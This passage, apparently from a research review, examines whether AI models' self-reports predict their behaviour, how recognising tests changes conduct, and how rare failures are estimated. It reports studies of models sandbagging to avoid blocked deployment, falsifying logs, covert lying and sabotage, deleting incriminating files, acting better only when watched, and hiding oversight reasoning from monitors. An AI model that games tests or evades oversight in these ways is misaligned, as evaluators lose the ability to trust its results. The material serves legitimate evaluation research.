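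When the questions and the task shared a conversation, intention-type questions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across the three tasks under voluntary control (all but implicit bias). This is within the range for people, although the prompts did not include any instruction to be consistent. For each task, the better of the two Big Five traits tested correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were statistically significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and two of those three were in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

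The average hides large differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.75 across all the tasks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.53, meaning it tended to do the opposite of what it said. The theory also may not have firmly determined the comparisons in advance, because the paper's main text matches honesty with attitude and risk-taking with perceived control, while the appendix matches them the other way round.

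### Moving the questions to another conversation

Kocielnik and colleagues consider two mechanisms that could make a model's words match its behavior. One is a shared cause, in which something lasting in the model, presumably a product of its training, shapes both. The other is priming, in which the model's answers are still in its context when it starts the task and act as a weak instruction.

To tell these apart, the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations with the same settings. Answers the model doesn't see can't prime it, so any agreement that remains should come from a shared cause. The last two columns of the table show how closely the model's self-reports, and its behaviour, matched between the two arrangements.

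| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Sycophancy is the clearest case of priming. The models' self-descriptions were much the same in both arrangements, but their behaviour changed when the questions were not in the same conversation. For Qwen3 235B, the pattern of behaviour almost exactly reversed (−0.96). If an evaluator has a model state that it will stick to its own judgement and then tests it in the same conversation, her questions may have produced the firmness she records. Kocielnik and colleagues warn that a safety audit run this way could systematically underestimate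 how sycophantic a model is in use.

Most of the agreement on honesty remained across separate conversations. However, the task measures how a model handles confidence in its factual answers, which differs somewhat from whether it would invent a web search. A few models also account for much of the result. When the researchers pooled the tasks, nine of the 11 models showed no positive correlation across separate conversations, although two of the nine had already been negative within one conversation. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 within one conversation to −0.14 across separate ones. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66, up from 0.38) kept a clearly positive correlation.

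The experiment gives better evidence for priming than for a shared cause in training. A model's training is the same in every run, so it can't by itself explain why some runs differ from others. In separate conversations, the only things that carry over are the randomness setting, the seed and the standing instructions. One set of instructions might, for example, lead the model both to endorse careful confidence and to show it. That would be a real link between words and conduct, but it would be a reaction to instructions and not obviously a lasting trait. (This is an objection to the interpretation, and Kocielnik and colleagues don't discuss it in these terms.)

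Having the models play 30 different characters, to test whether a more definite identity would help, made self-reports more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. But no model regained a positive correlation it had lost, and the figure for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A company that gives its assistant a character may therefore get an assistant that describes itself distinctively but doesn't behave as described.

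### Why professed fairness went with more bias

On implicit bias, models gave more stereotyped responses in the runs where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. The same sometimes happens in people who are strongly motivated to suppress a bias. The effect was strongest in the two Claude models (−0.97 and −0.95) and slight or absent in Qwen3 235B, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o mini. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training changes what models say about bias more than it changes their associations. The result barely changed when they separated the conversations, so they attribute it to a shared cause.

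A reliable negative correlation between self-reports and behaviour would still be useful, since an evaluator could reverse the forecast. But she would first need to know the sign of the correlation for each model, which requires measuring the behaviour.

The scoring may also have produced part of the effect. Kocielnik and colleagues adjusted the sign of the behavioural score according to whether the questions were about a policy of unbiased sorting or one of quick, intuitive sorting. Suppose a model's bias is 0.5 in every run, and it rates the unbiased policy 5 and the intuitive policy 2. If that bias is scored as −0.5 under the unbiased policy and +0.5 under the intuitive one, the higher rating always goes with the lower score, and the correlation is −1 even though the behaviour never changed. The researchers report that the result also held when they analysed the contrast between the two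 policies, which may answer this worry. Still, the scoring is a reason not to read the correlation of −0.97 as proof that a model's bias grows with its professed fairness.

### Comparing one model with another

A developer choosing between models needs to know whether the one that describes itself as more cautious also behaves more cautiously. Kocielnik and colleagues think self-report is useful for this, because differences between models' self-reports correlated with differences in their behaviour. Studies with more models offer less support for this view.

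Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether questionnaires fail only because their traits were designed for people. He wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each. He derived five traits from the answers: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards, with reliabilities of at least 0.93.

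He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests. Three language models rated all of them on the same five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The correlations below are across models.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI ratings | Human and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
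| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings. People rated guardedness, the trait closest to safety, more reliably than any other trait, so noisy ratings can't easily explain why self-reports failed to predict it. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with only 25 models this could still be chance. Self-reported verbosity also had a correlation of only 0.12 with how many words the models wrote.

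The figures for responsiveness contain a warning for anyone who uses language models as graders. Self-report agreed much better with the AI judges than with people who rated the same replies. If one underlying quality explained all three sets of scores, self-report should correlate with human ratings at no less than

0.53 × 0.59 ≈ 0.31,

but the actual figure was 0.18. The shortfall could be chance, and the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is only just significant (p = 0.04, with no correction for testing several traits). Still, language models may share an idea of what a helpful assistant is like, which would influence both how they describe themselves and how they grade others. A developer who checked self-reports only against AI graders might conclude that they work. Controlling for the length and formatting of the replies did not remove the association.

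The situational judgement tests that Taubenfeld and colleagues built at Google allow a closer comparison, because they wrote each scenario to test a statement that the model had also rated. All 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness. Yet in scenarios where people disagreed about the right choice, most models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. In a scenario where people agreed, a user had five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hadn't checked her savings or work schedule. Grok 4 told her to book, while all the human raters preferred to wait.

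The middle of a rating scale isn't really equivalent to a rate of 50 per cent, since the rate depends on how tempting the scenarios are. The rankings are better evidence. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice. Within a single model, the statements it agreed with most were not reliably the ones it followed most, and for several traits the relationship was negative. Taubenfeld and colleagues plot these results but don't report correlations, so the strength of the relationships is hard to compare with other findings.

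Random behaviour can't explain the mismatch between the models' self-reports and their recommendations. When researchers put the same scenario to a model 20 times, it recommended the same action more than 91 per cent of the time on average, even where people were evenly split. The models had stable leanings in particular situations that their self-reports did not reveal.

The errors also don't all run in one direction, so no single adjustment would correct them. Liu and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with choices in their own scenarios and found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset, where the models described themselves as more impulsive than their choices showed.

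People's questionnaire answers don't match their behaviour perfectly either, so a fair test needs a human comparison. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested short decision tasks on people and revised them over three rounds, ending with 11 on which people's behaviour correlated with their Big Five answers. They scored self-report and behaviour for each trait and averaged the squared differences. The average was 0.445 for people, 0.849 for Qwen3-32B and 1.541 for the largest Qwen3 model. These figures correspond to typical gaps of about 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2 points on a five-point scale. The comparison favours people because the researchers selected tasks on which people's answers and behaviour agreed. A small gap also doesn't necessarily show that self-report predicts behaviour. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.189, better than people, by staying near the middle of the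 scale on everything.

### Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in a model

A person who agrees with a questionnaire item saying she is forgiving may be remembering times she forgave people, whereas a model may only be recognising that the item is about agreeableness and that agreeableness is good. Song, Choi and colleagues looked for evidence of such recognition in eight openly available models in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025).

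They used standard questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and on ten basic values, such as benevolence and power. To measure behaviour, they took 104 real queries, each with five possible replies that earlier research had linked to particular traits and values. They calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply, then ranked the traits and values by how likely the matching replies were.

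Two questionnaires on the same subject ranked a model's values or traits similarly, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77. Rankings from questionnaires agreed much less with rankings from the model's replies, with correlations of about 0.30 for values and between 0.11 and 0.26 for traits. With only five traits to rank, one or two swaps can change a correlation a lot. People's questionnaire answers did predict which of the same replies they identified with. However, saying that a reply resembles your own thinking is another self-report, so this was an easier test than the one given to the models.

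The models were good at recognising what a standard questionnaire item measures, scoring between 0.69 and 0.83 on average on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the queries and replies, they scored only 0.09. Song and colleagues then rewrote the questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The trait being measured explained 49 per cent of the variation in a model's answers to the original Big Five items, but 24 per cent for the rewritten ones. For the values questionnaire, the share fell from 53 to 43 per cent, though this drop could be due to chance.

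Much of the orderliness that made the profiles look like personalities may therefore come from the models reading the items well. Training probably adds to it. In four pairs of models, the versions trained to follow instructions gave more orderly answers than the untrained versions to the original values items, but not to the rewritten ones. People can also guess what a questionnaire is for and give the approved answer, so models may differ from people only in degree.

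Rewriting the items also brought the questionnaire results closer to the models' replies, so better wording might recover some real information. But the format of a question matters too. Contreras wrote some items as short scenarios with four options, and these ranked the 25 models in an order unrelated to the ranking from direct statements about the same tendencies (correlation −0.07). If two forms of self-report disagree this much, at most one can be measuring the intended tendency.

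Results from role-play are similar. When Song and colleagues told models to answer as an old person or a left-wing voter, the models' questionnaire answers moved in roughly the same direction as the values of real Europeans in those groups. The probabilities of their replies also moved, but in directions unrelated to the human differences. Judged by the questionnaire alone, the models would have seemed much better at playing these people than they were.

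### Trait and value measures that did predict

Some researchers report better predictions from traits inferred from a model's choices. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) had models play police officers with different backgrounds and styles. Experts wrote 20 scenarios, each with six reasonable responses that expressed different traits, and a language model produced variations on them. The paper reports that trait scores from these scenarios were better than a conventional personality questionnaire at predicting results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and EmoBench, which tests emotional understanding. Most of the work used one small model, Gemma-3-4B, and it mainly shows that different assigned characters have consistent effects, with less evidence about how a model behaves without an assigned character.

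Chiu and colleagues applied the same idea to values in 2025 with LitmusValues. They ranked each model's values by the choices it made in dilemmas, and report that these rankings helped predict risky behaviour on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. Both results support inferring dispositions, but they offer little support for self-report because neither method relies on the model's description of itself.

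Changing a model's behaviour can also make its self-description more accurate. Yang and colleagues had models state their traits before each decision, say which ones the situation involved and plan how to act consistently with them. This reduced the gap between self-report and behaviour in 12 of the 13 models they could compare, as would be expected from priming. A developer could use this method to make an assistant behave as it describes itself, but the smaller gap is not evidence that the description was accurate beforehand.

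### From laboratory tasks to live use

Card games and word-association tests differ from an assistant's usual work, so a model might describe that work accurately and still play cards in a way its description doesn't predict. This is a fair criticism of the experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, whose tasks involved no tools and no long conversations. None of these studies compared self-reports with production traffic, so the correlation that matters most to a developer is unknown.

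The objection applies less to the studies of advice and ordinary requests. People do ask chatbots whether to book a holiday, and Contreras's prompts resembled everyday use. But these tests still had artificial features. Taubenfeld and colleagues made the models choose one option in no more than two sentences, because most of them would not commit otherwise. Contreras used only 20 prompts, which might have given some tendencies little chance to appear.

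If laboratory tasks are a poor guide to live use, the favourable results are in doubt too. The correlation of 0.40 comes from the same card game, moral dilemmas and factual questions, in conversations where the model could still see its questionnaire answers. A deployed assistant can rarely see such answers while it works. The results from separate conversations, which are closer to real conditions, are worse.

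A developer that already measures misbehaviour after release could run a direct test with little extra work. Before each release, it could ask the new model about specific acts in fresh conversations, such as how often it would report a search it had not run. It could then register the answers as forecasts and score them against live traffic, as Williams and colleagues did with deployment simulation. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, some kinds of false claims became more common and others less. Answers about each act could have forecast this, which a single honesty score could not, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect that they would have.

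Until someone runs such a test, the case for specific questions over broad traits is fairly good, but it rests mostly on conversations where priming was possible. How far an evaluator can trust the answers depends on the behaviour. Self-report might serve as a quick first screen for how a model handles confidence, provided the evaluator has checked it against that model's actual behaviour. Sycophancy depends so heavily on what is already in the conversation that the evaluator would have to test for it directly.

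## Whether a test still counts when the model recognises it

Testing directly for sycophancy or any other behaviour helps only if the model acts in the test much as it does elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would make the evaluator's forecast too optimistic. Evaluators use the term "evaluation awareness" for cases where a model recognises or merely suspects a test. Psychologists have long had the same problem with people, since job applicants, for example, nearly always know they are being assessed.

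### Faked answers and best effort

A job applicant has a reason to agree with "I always finish what I start", whether or not it is true. People can raise their scores on personality questionnaires by trying to make a good impression, and applicants tend to describe themselves as more conscientious than people with nothing at stake. How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. If every applicant added five points, their ranking and the validity coefficient would stay the same, so faking hurts an employer mainly when some applicants exaggerate more than others. A safety evaluator usually wants to know the rate of misbehaviour itself, so her forecasts would be wrong even if every model behaved better by the same amount when tested.

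Work samples are harder to fake because people have to do the actual task, such as repairing a gearbox, but they can still try harder than they normally do. In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared the everyday and best performance of supermarket cashiers. They measured everyday performance by the average number of items each cashier scanned and the number of cancelled entries per shift, and best performance by timing the cashiers during several short periods of observation. They found little relation between the two, so the fastest cashiers in a timed trial were not reliably the fastest on an ordinary shift. A later meta-analysis estimated the correlation between best and everyday performance at 0.42, so someone can still do well on one and poorly on the other. Ability seems to matter more for best performance, and motivation more for everyday performance.

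*Understanding and Assessing Cultural Intelligence* gives three criteria for a test of best performance. People must know they are being evaluated, they must know and accept that they should do their best, and the test must be short enough for them to stay focused. An evaluator measuring a model's capability wants the first two to hold, but one measuring a disposition wants the model not to know it is being evaluated.

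### Three measures of awareness

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

1. *Detection.* A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read a finished transcript and judged whether it came from ordinary use or from a test. This shows whether the model can tell the difference when someone asks.
2. *Stated awareness.* A monitor, which was another language model, searched the original model's written reasoning for explicit remarks that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.
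3. *Metagaming.* A second monitor looked for reasoning about oversight, such as how someone might grade the answer or whether anyone would check it.

They applied all three to ordinary ChatGPT conversations and to traditional tests, including tests of scheming, impossible coding tasks, mathematics questions and ordinary programming problems.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Production conversations |
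|---|---|---|
| Detection | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Stated awareness (alignment tests only) | 1.20–26.80% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector recognised private tests as easily as public ones. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments, which do resemble tests.

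In simulated deployment, where the model continues real conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production. Even at 2.6 times the production rate, the detector would have labelled about 14 per cent of simulated conversations as tests, compared with nearly all of the traditional ones. But this was an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations with users. Before a release, the new model has to continue its predecessor's conversations, and earlier replies in another model's style might help it recognise the test.

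The measures can differ widely on the same test. The detector labelled nearly all the programming and mathematics transcripts as tests, but the model never remarked in them that someone was testing its alignment. Detection probably overstates how often a model is aware of a test while it works, because the detector is asked directly and sees the whole transcript. A model can also recognise a test without writing that down, so stated awareness is probably an underestimate.

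### How much a recognised test could hide

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of cases when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If *s* is the share of cases in which it suspects a test, the evaluator will observe a rate of

*s* × 0 + (1 − *s*) × 5%.

If a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of cases when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does, an evaluator whose test it recognises 80 per cent of the time will measure a rate of 0.2 × 5% = 1%. If the model suspects a test in 5 per cent of cases after release, its rate there will be 0.95 × 5% = 4.75%, nearly five times the rate in the test.

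The result depends on the assumption that suspicion changes the model's behaviour. If the model misbehaved in 5 per cent of cases either way, the test would show the correct rate even if the model recognised it every time. The detection rate of 99 per cent for traditional tests therefore doesn't show by itself that their results are wrong.

An evaluator can estimate how often a model would misbehave if it never recognised a test by comparing versions that differ in realism. Suppose the model recognises one version 80 per cent of the time and misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs, while it recognises a more realistic version 20 per cent of the time and misbehaves in 4 per cent. A straight line through these two results gives a misbehaviour rate of 5 per cent at zero recognition. This works only if both versions tempt the model equally. Sorting the runs of a single test by whether the model stated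 a suspicion is less reliable, because the most blatant temptations are probably also the easiest to recognise.

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the model recognised the test in some runs. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 runs, the evaluator can usually rule out a misbehaviour rate above about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But if the model suspected a test in 80 of those runs, only the other 20 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and zero out of 20 is compatible with a rate as high as 14 per cent.

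### Recognising a test without behaving better

In tabletop games, a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) applies the term to models that reason about feedback or oversight outside the story of the scenario. This is broader than evaluation awareness. A model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming even if it has no view on whether the situation is a test. A model can also metagame while being wrong about what its overseers want.

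Researchers studied OpenAI's reasoning model o3 during training meant to make it more capable, before it had any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of cases with explicit remarks about alignment testing rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this training included no such tests. Metagaming rose on capability tests as well. In one test it increased steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase. The model also developed odd terms for oversight, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", which a search for obvious words like "test" would have missed. The researchers found them only after extensive reading by hand.

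More metagaming did not reliably mean better behaviour. In one scenario, the model fills in a private survey that will decide which powers it receives later. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse to grant those powers if the answers look too power-seeking. As training went on, o3 reasoned more about oversight and about what might earn reward, but its rate of bad behaviour fluctuated with no clear trend. A model can also recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the evaluator rewards obedience. It might then follow a dangerous instruction that it was supposed to refuse.

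In another scenario, the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will prevent its deployment, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. Between the end of capability training and o3's release, metagaming on this test rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent of cases and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tried a version in which a low score would prevent deployment. In that version, reasoning about the evaluation did not increase significantly during capability training, although it had in the original. Whether a model reasons about a test seems to depend partly on the consequences of its score.

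Nor does suspicion always make a model look safer, since one model in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* deceived less when the prompts looked more like real use.

In a test where o3 could falsify a log, misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent between the capability training and release, and metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. These good results are hard to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had learned to leave its thoughts about oversight out of its written reasoning.

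### Experiments that change the model's suspicion

To learn whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness and keep the situation the same. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, did this by inserting remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" into models' written reasoning, or removing them, and letting the models continue. The models took covert actions, such as lying or sabotage, less often when the remarks were inserted and more often when they were removed.

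The same project trained o3 to avoid covert actions, and their average rate over 26 tests fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent. Stated awareness rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent, and the researchers thought it likely that awareness had caused part of the improvement. The awareness that o3 put into words can explain very little of it, however. Even if every run with a stated suspicion was free of covert actions, the other 95.5 per cent of runs had a rate of only

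0.4% / 0.955 ≈ 0.42%.

If awareness explains much of the fall, most of it must be awareness that the model didn't express.

Anthropic tried to affect the model's unstated awareness of being tested by changing its internal activity. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers identified several internal directions associated with recognising a test. They found some by contrasting pairs of statements, such as one that the assistant is talking with a user and one that it is being tested in a simulated conversation. They then suppressed one direction at a time while the model worked through scenarios meant to elicit misbehaviour.

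| Test | Stated awareness, unaltered model | Misaligned actions, unaltered model | Highest rate of misaligned actions with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Suppressing any of the directions reduced stated awareness on the first test. As a control, the researchers altered ten randomly chosen internal features by the same amount. This reduced stated awareness less and produced no misaligned actions, so the effect was probably not just a result of disturbing the model.

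The results support a weaker claim than some commentators' conclusion that Sonnet 4.5's clean scores had measured only its ability to recognise tests. On the first test, most directions gave rates of misbehaviour between 1 and 5 per cent or had no effect, and the 8–9 per cent came from the most effective ones. Anthropic had also chosen the strength of the intervention to make its effects as visible as possible without making the model incoherent. Even then, Sonnet 4.5 did better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 per cent of cases on the first test and over 40 per cent on the second. In the financial scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 stated only one time in ten that it suspected a test, and it behaved well with or without the intervention.

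Suppressing awareness of being tested had a larger effect on a version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training, which then sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 did on the first test. Anthropic concluded that this awareness probably accounts for some of the improvement during training, and that the model's behaviour also improved in ways unrelated to it.

The 8–9 per cent is also a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave if it believed a situation was real. In one case, the unaltered model refused to delete files that would have incriminated it. When Anthropic suppressed a direction, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files, without any of the written deliberation that usually precedes such an act. Anthropic suggests that the model may have begun taking every available action without considering the ethics, or that the intervention had slightly damaged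 its reasoning. Anthropic also cannot rule out that its directions combine recognition of tests with a tendency to behave well. Suppressing such a direction would make the model behave worse even if recognising the test had no effect on its behaviour.

A check that did not intervene on the model gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic ran the earlier version ten times on each of the 100 prompts and examined the runs in which the model did not say it suspected a test. Internal features linked to awareness predicted which of these runs would be misaligned better than chance, but only weakly. Unstated recognition therefore seems to influence normal behaviour somewhat, though it explains only a small part of the variation between runs.

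Longer conversations, in which another model played the user and tried to provoke misconduct, gave similar results. Suppressing awareness made Sonnet 4.5 more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but the model did not start pursuing harmful aims of its own. Anthropic adds that awareness could improve a model's behaviour even if the model isn't scheming, because recognising a test might remind it of its ethical principles. The forecast would be too low in either case, but a developer would worry much more about a model that hides its intentions than about one that is sometimes careless when nothing prompts it to think about ethics.

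Outsiders disagreed about how much evaluation awareness mattered. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which had tested Sonnet 4.5 independently, could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thought awareness was not the main explanation, because the model had also improved in situations that it could easily meet in real use and so could not identify as tests. That is a good argument if those situations contained no clues that they were tests, but people may be worse than models at judging this.

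### Which tests can escape recognition

Questionnaires are the easiest tests for a model to recognise, because a series of statements to rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" looks like nothing else. Song and colleagues rewrote items to hide their purpose, but still presented them as a questionnaire. A situational judgement test can look more like an ordinary request for advice, unless the evaluator makes the model choose from a list.

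Replicas have a clear advantage, because an evaluator can keep removing the features that make them recognisable. *LURE* hides its test request behind a realistic agent session, and deployment simulation has no test request at all. But few ordinary conversations contain a serious temptation, and adding one makes the scenario artificial again. After its work on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic called for realistic tests of high-stakes misbehaviour and described the problem as "central, but solvable". It argued that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would not be enough.

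Even with a perfectly realistic replica, metagaming in real use would remain a problem. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report confirmed cases in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT replies, though the two rates come from different models and can't be compared directly. They worry about a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is monitoring it. Such a model might misbehave where it has reason to think nobody keeps records, for example in work with strict limits on data retention. A forecast of misbehaviour based on ordinary traffic could be right on average but far too low for users in those settings. To check this, the evaluator would have to build separate replicas of the settings that seem unmonitored.

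Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as in the incidents that the UK's AI Security Institute warned of. An evaluator who checks only whether the model recognises tests will miss this error.

Internal measures may reveal recognition that the model doesn't express, and reading them need not change what the model does. An evaluator could compare the readings from the replica with those from real use and treat a large difference as a sign that the replica needs work. Suppressing recognition is riskier because of the side effects Anthropic found. Training a model until the readings fall is riskier still. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against written reasoning or probes may teach a model to avoid detection, and the developer would then no longer know whether the model still recognised tests.

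### What developers have reported since

Anthropic has treated recognition as a reason to set results aside. It withheld the full results of a set of extreme scenarios that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In a system card passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic explained that the model had clearly said it suspected a test in all three kinds of scenario. Because the set consisted of many variants of three basic stories, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the variants in which it said nothing, and did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in the real situations.

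Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voices awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did. Its internal activity also appears to differ between tests and real use in most cases. Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, but considers the trend worth watching closely. A modest average effect is reassuring about common misbehaviour but less so about severe misbehaviour, where the difference between a rate of zero and 1 per cent could decide whether the developer releases the model.

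A model's remarks about being tested may also become a less reliable sign that it has recognised the test, given the drop in monitorability that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. If models also voice fewer of their suspicions, an evaluator who counts such remarks could measure a fall in awareness from one model to the next even though the models recognise her tests as often as before.

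## What either approach can say about rare and unprecedented situations

Even if a model never recognised a test, an evaluator could still miss its worst failures. Some are too rare to appear in her sample. Others depend on powers or access that no earlier model had, such as control of a company's payments, so records of past use can't include them.

### How much a clean sample rules out

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in every 10 million conversations. The chance that a simulation of 1 million conversations contains at least one such failure is

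1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

The evaluator would have less than a one in ten chance of seeing a single case, and would need about 30 million conversations to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

If she does see no failures in 1 million conversations, the usual 95 per cent upper limit is the rate *p* at which so clean a sample would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^1,000,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 per million.

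At that rate, a billion conversations would still contain 3,000 failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, so a failure that occurs once in 10 million messages would happen about 250 times a day.

### Sampling risky cases on purpose

An evaluator can learn more from the same number of conversations by drawing extra ones from where she expects trouble, then correcting for having done so. Say that one conversation in 100 gives the model permission to delete files, that the failure occurs in one in 100,000 of those, and that it occurs nowhere else. Its overall rate is one in 10 million. A random million conversations would contain about 10,000 risky ones, with 0.1 failures expected among them. If she draws half of her million from the risky group, she can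 expect five. She then multiplies the rate in that group by the group's share of real use:

5/500,000 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million.

This works only for risks she has thought of. The other half of her sample comes from the remaining 99 per cent of traffic. Even if she finds no failures there, the failure rate in that traffic could still be as high as 6 per million, 60 times the rate she has just measured. Williams and colleagues propose this kind of sampling for future versions of deployment simulation.

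Failures can also be rare because a model's answers to the same request vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small, openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent of them.

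Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate such probabilities with far fewer replies. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a direction to its internal activity, and sampled replies from that version. Each harmful reply then counts according to how likely the original model was to write it:

estimate = (1/*k*) × Σ [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*).

Here *k* is the number of replies, *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities of reply *x* under the original and the unsafe model, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If 50 of 500 replies are harmful, and each is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe model, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Someone who sampled 500 replies from the original model would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing any harmful replies. In the experiments, importance sampling matched brute-force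 estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

The direction measures harmfulness indirectly, but here it only affects which replies are sampled. If it tracks harmfulness poorly, the estimate becomes noisier but is still right on average, as long as the unsafe model can produce every reply the original model can.

Liu, Didier and colleagues get the same protection without an unsafe model. They start many replies to one prompt and pause them at set points. They group the unfinished replies by how close to failure they appear from the model's internal activity, then copy some and drop others so that each group has about the same number. Copies of a rare kind of reply carry less weight, so the group's total weight stays the same. For example, if 10 of 1,000 unfinished replies look dangerous, they could be copied to make 500, each with a weight of 1/50,000. If five of those end in failure, the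 estimated probability is 5/50,000, or one in 10,000.

These methods measure the risk of one exact wording, and the risk can be very different when the same request is worded another way. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat any safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million with the original wording to 28 per cent with the riskiest rewording. Their method also requires access to the model's internal workings, and they did not test it on long conversations or on models that reason before they answer.

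For events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, even the specialised methods become unreliable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several of them on very small models, where the rare event was the choice of a particular next token. Some methods often estimated exactly zero because their search found no input that triggered the event. Another tended to overestimate. Which method did best depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. For a catastrophic risk, a developer might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate, because an estimate of zero may only mean that the search failed.

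### Extrapolating from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast failures that had not yet occurred in testing. They used each request's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing a harmful reply. This chance can be above zero even if the request produced no harmful reply when tested. The highest elicitation probability is usually larger among 100,000 requests than among 1,000, and they found that it grows predictably with the number of requests.

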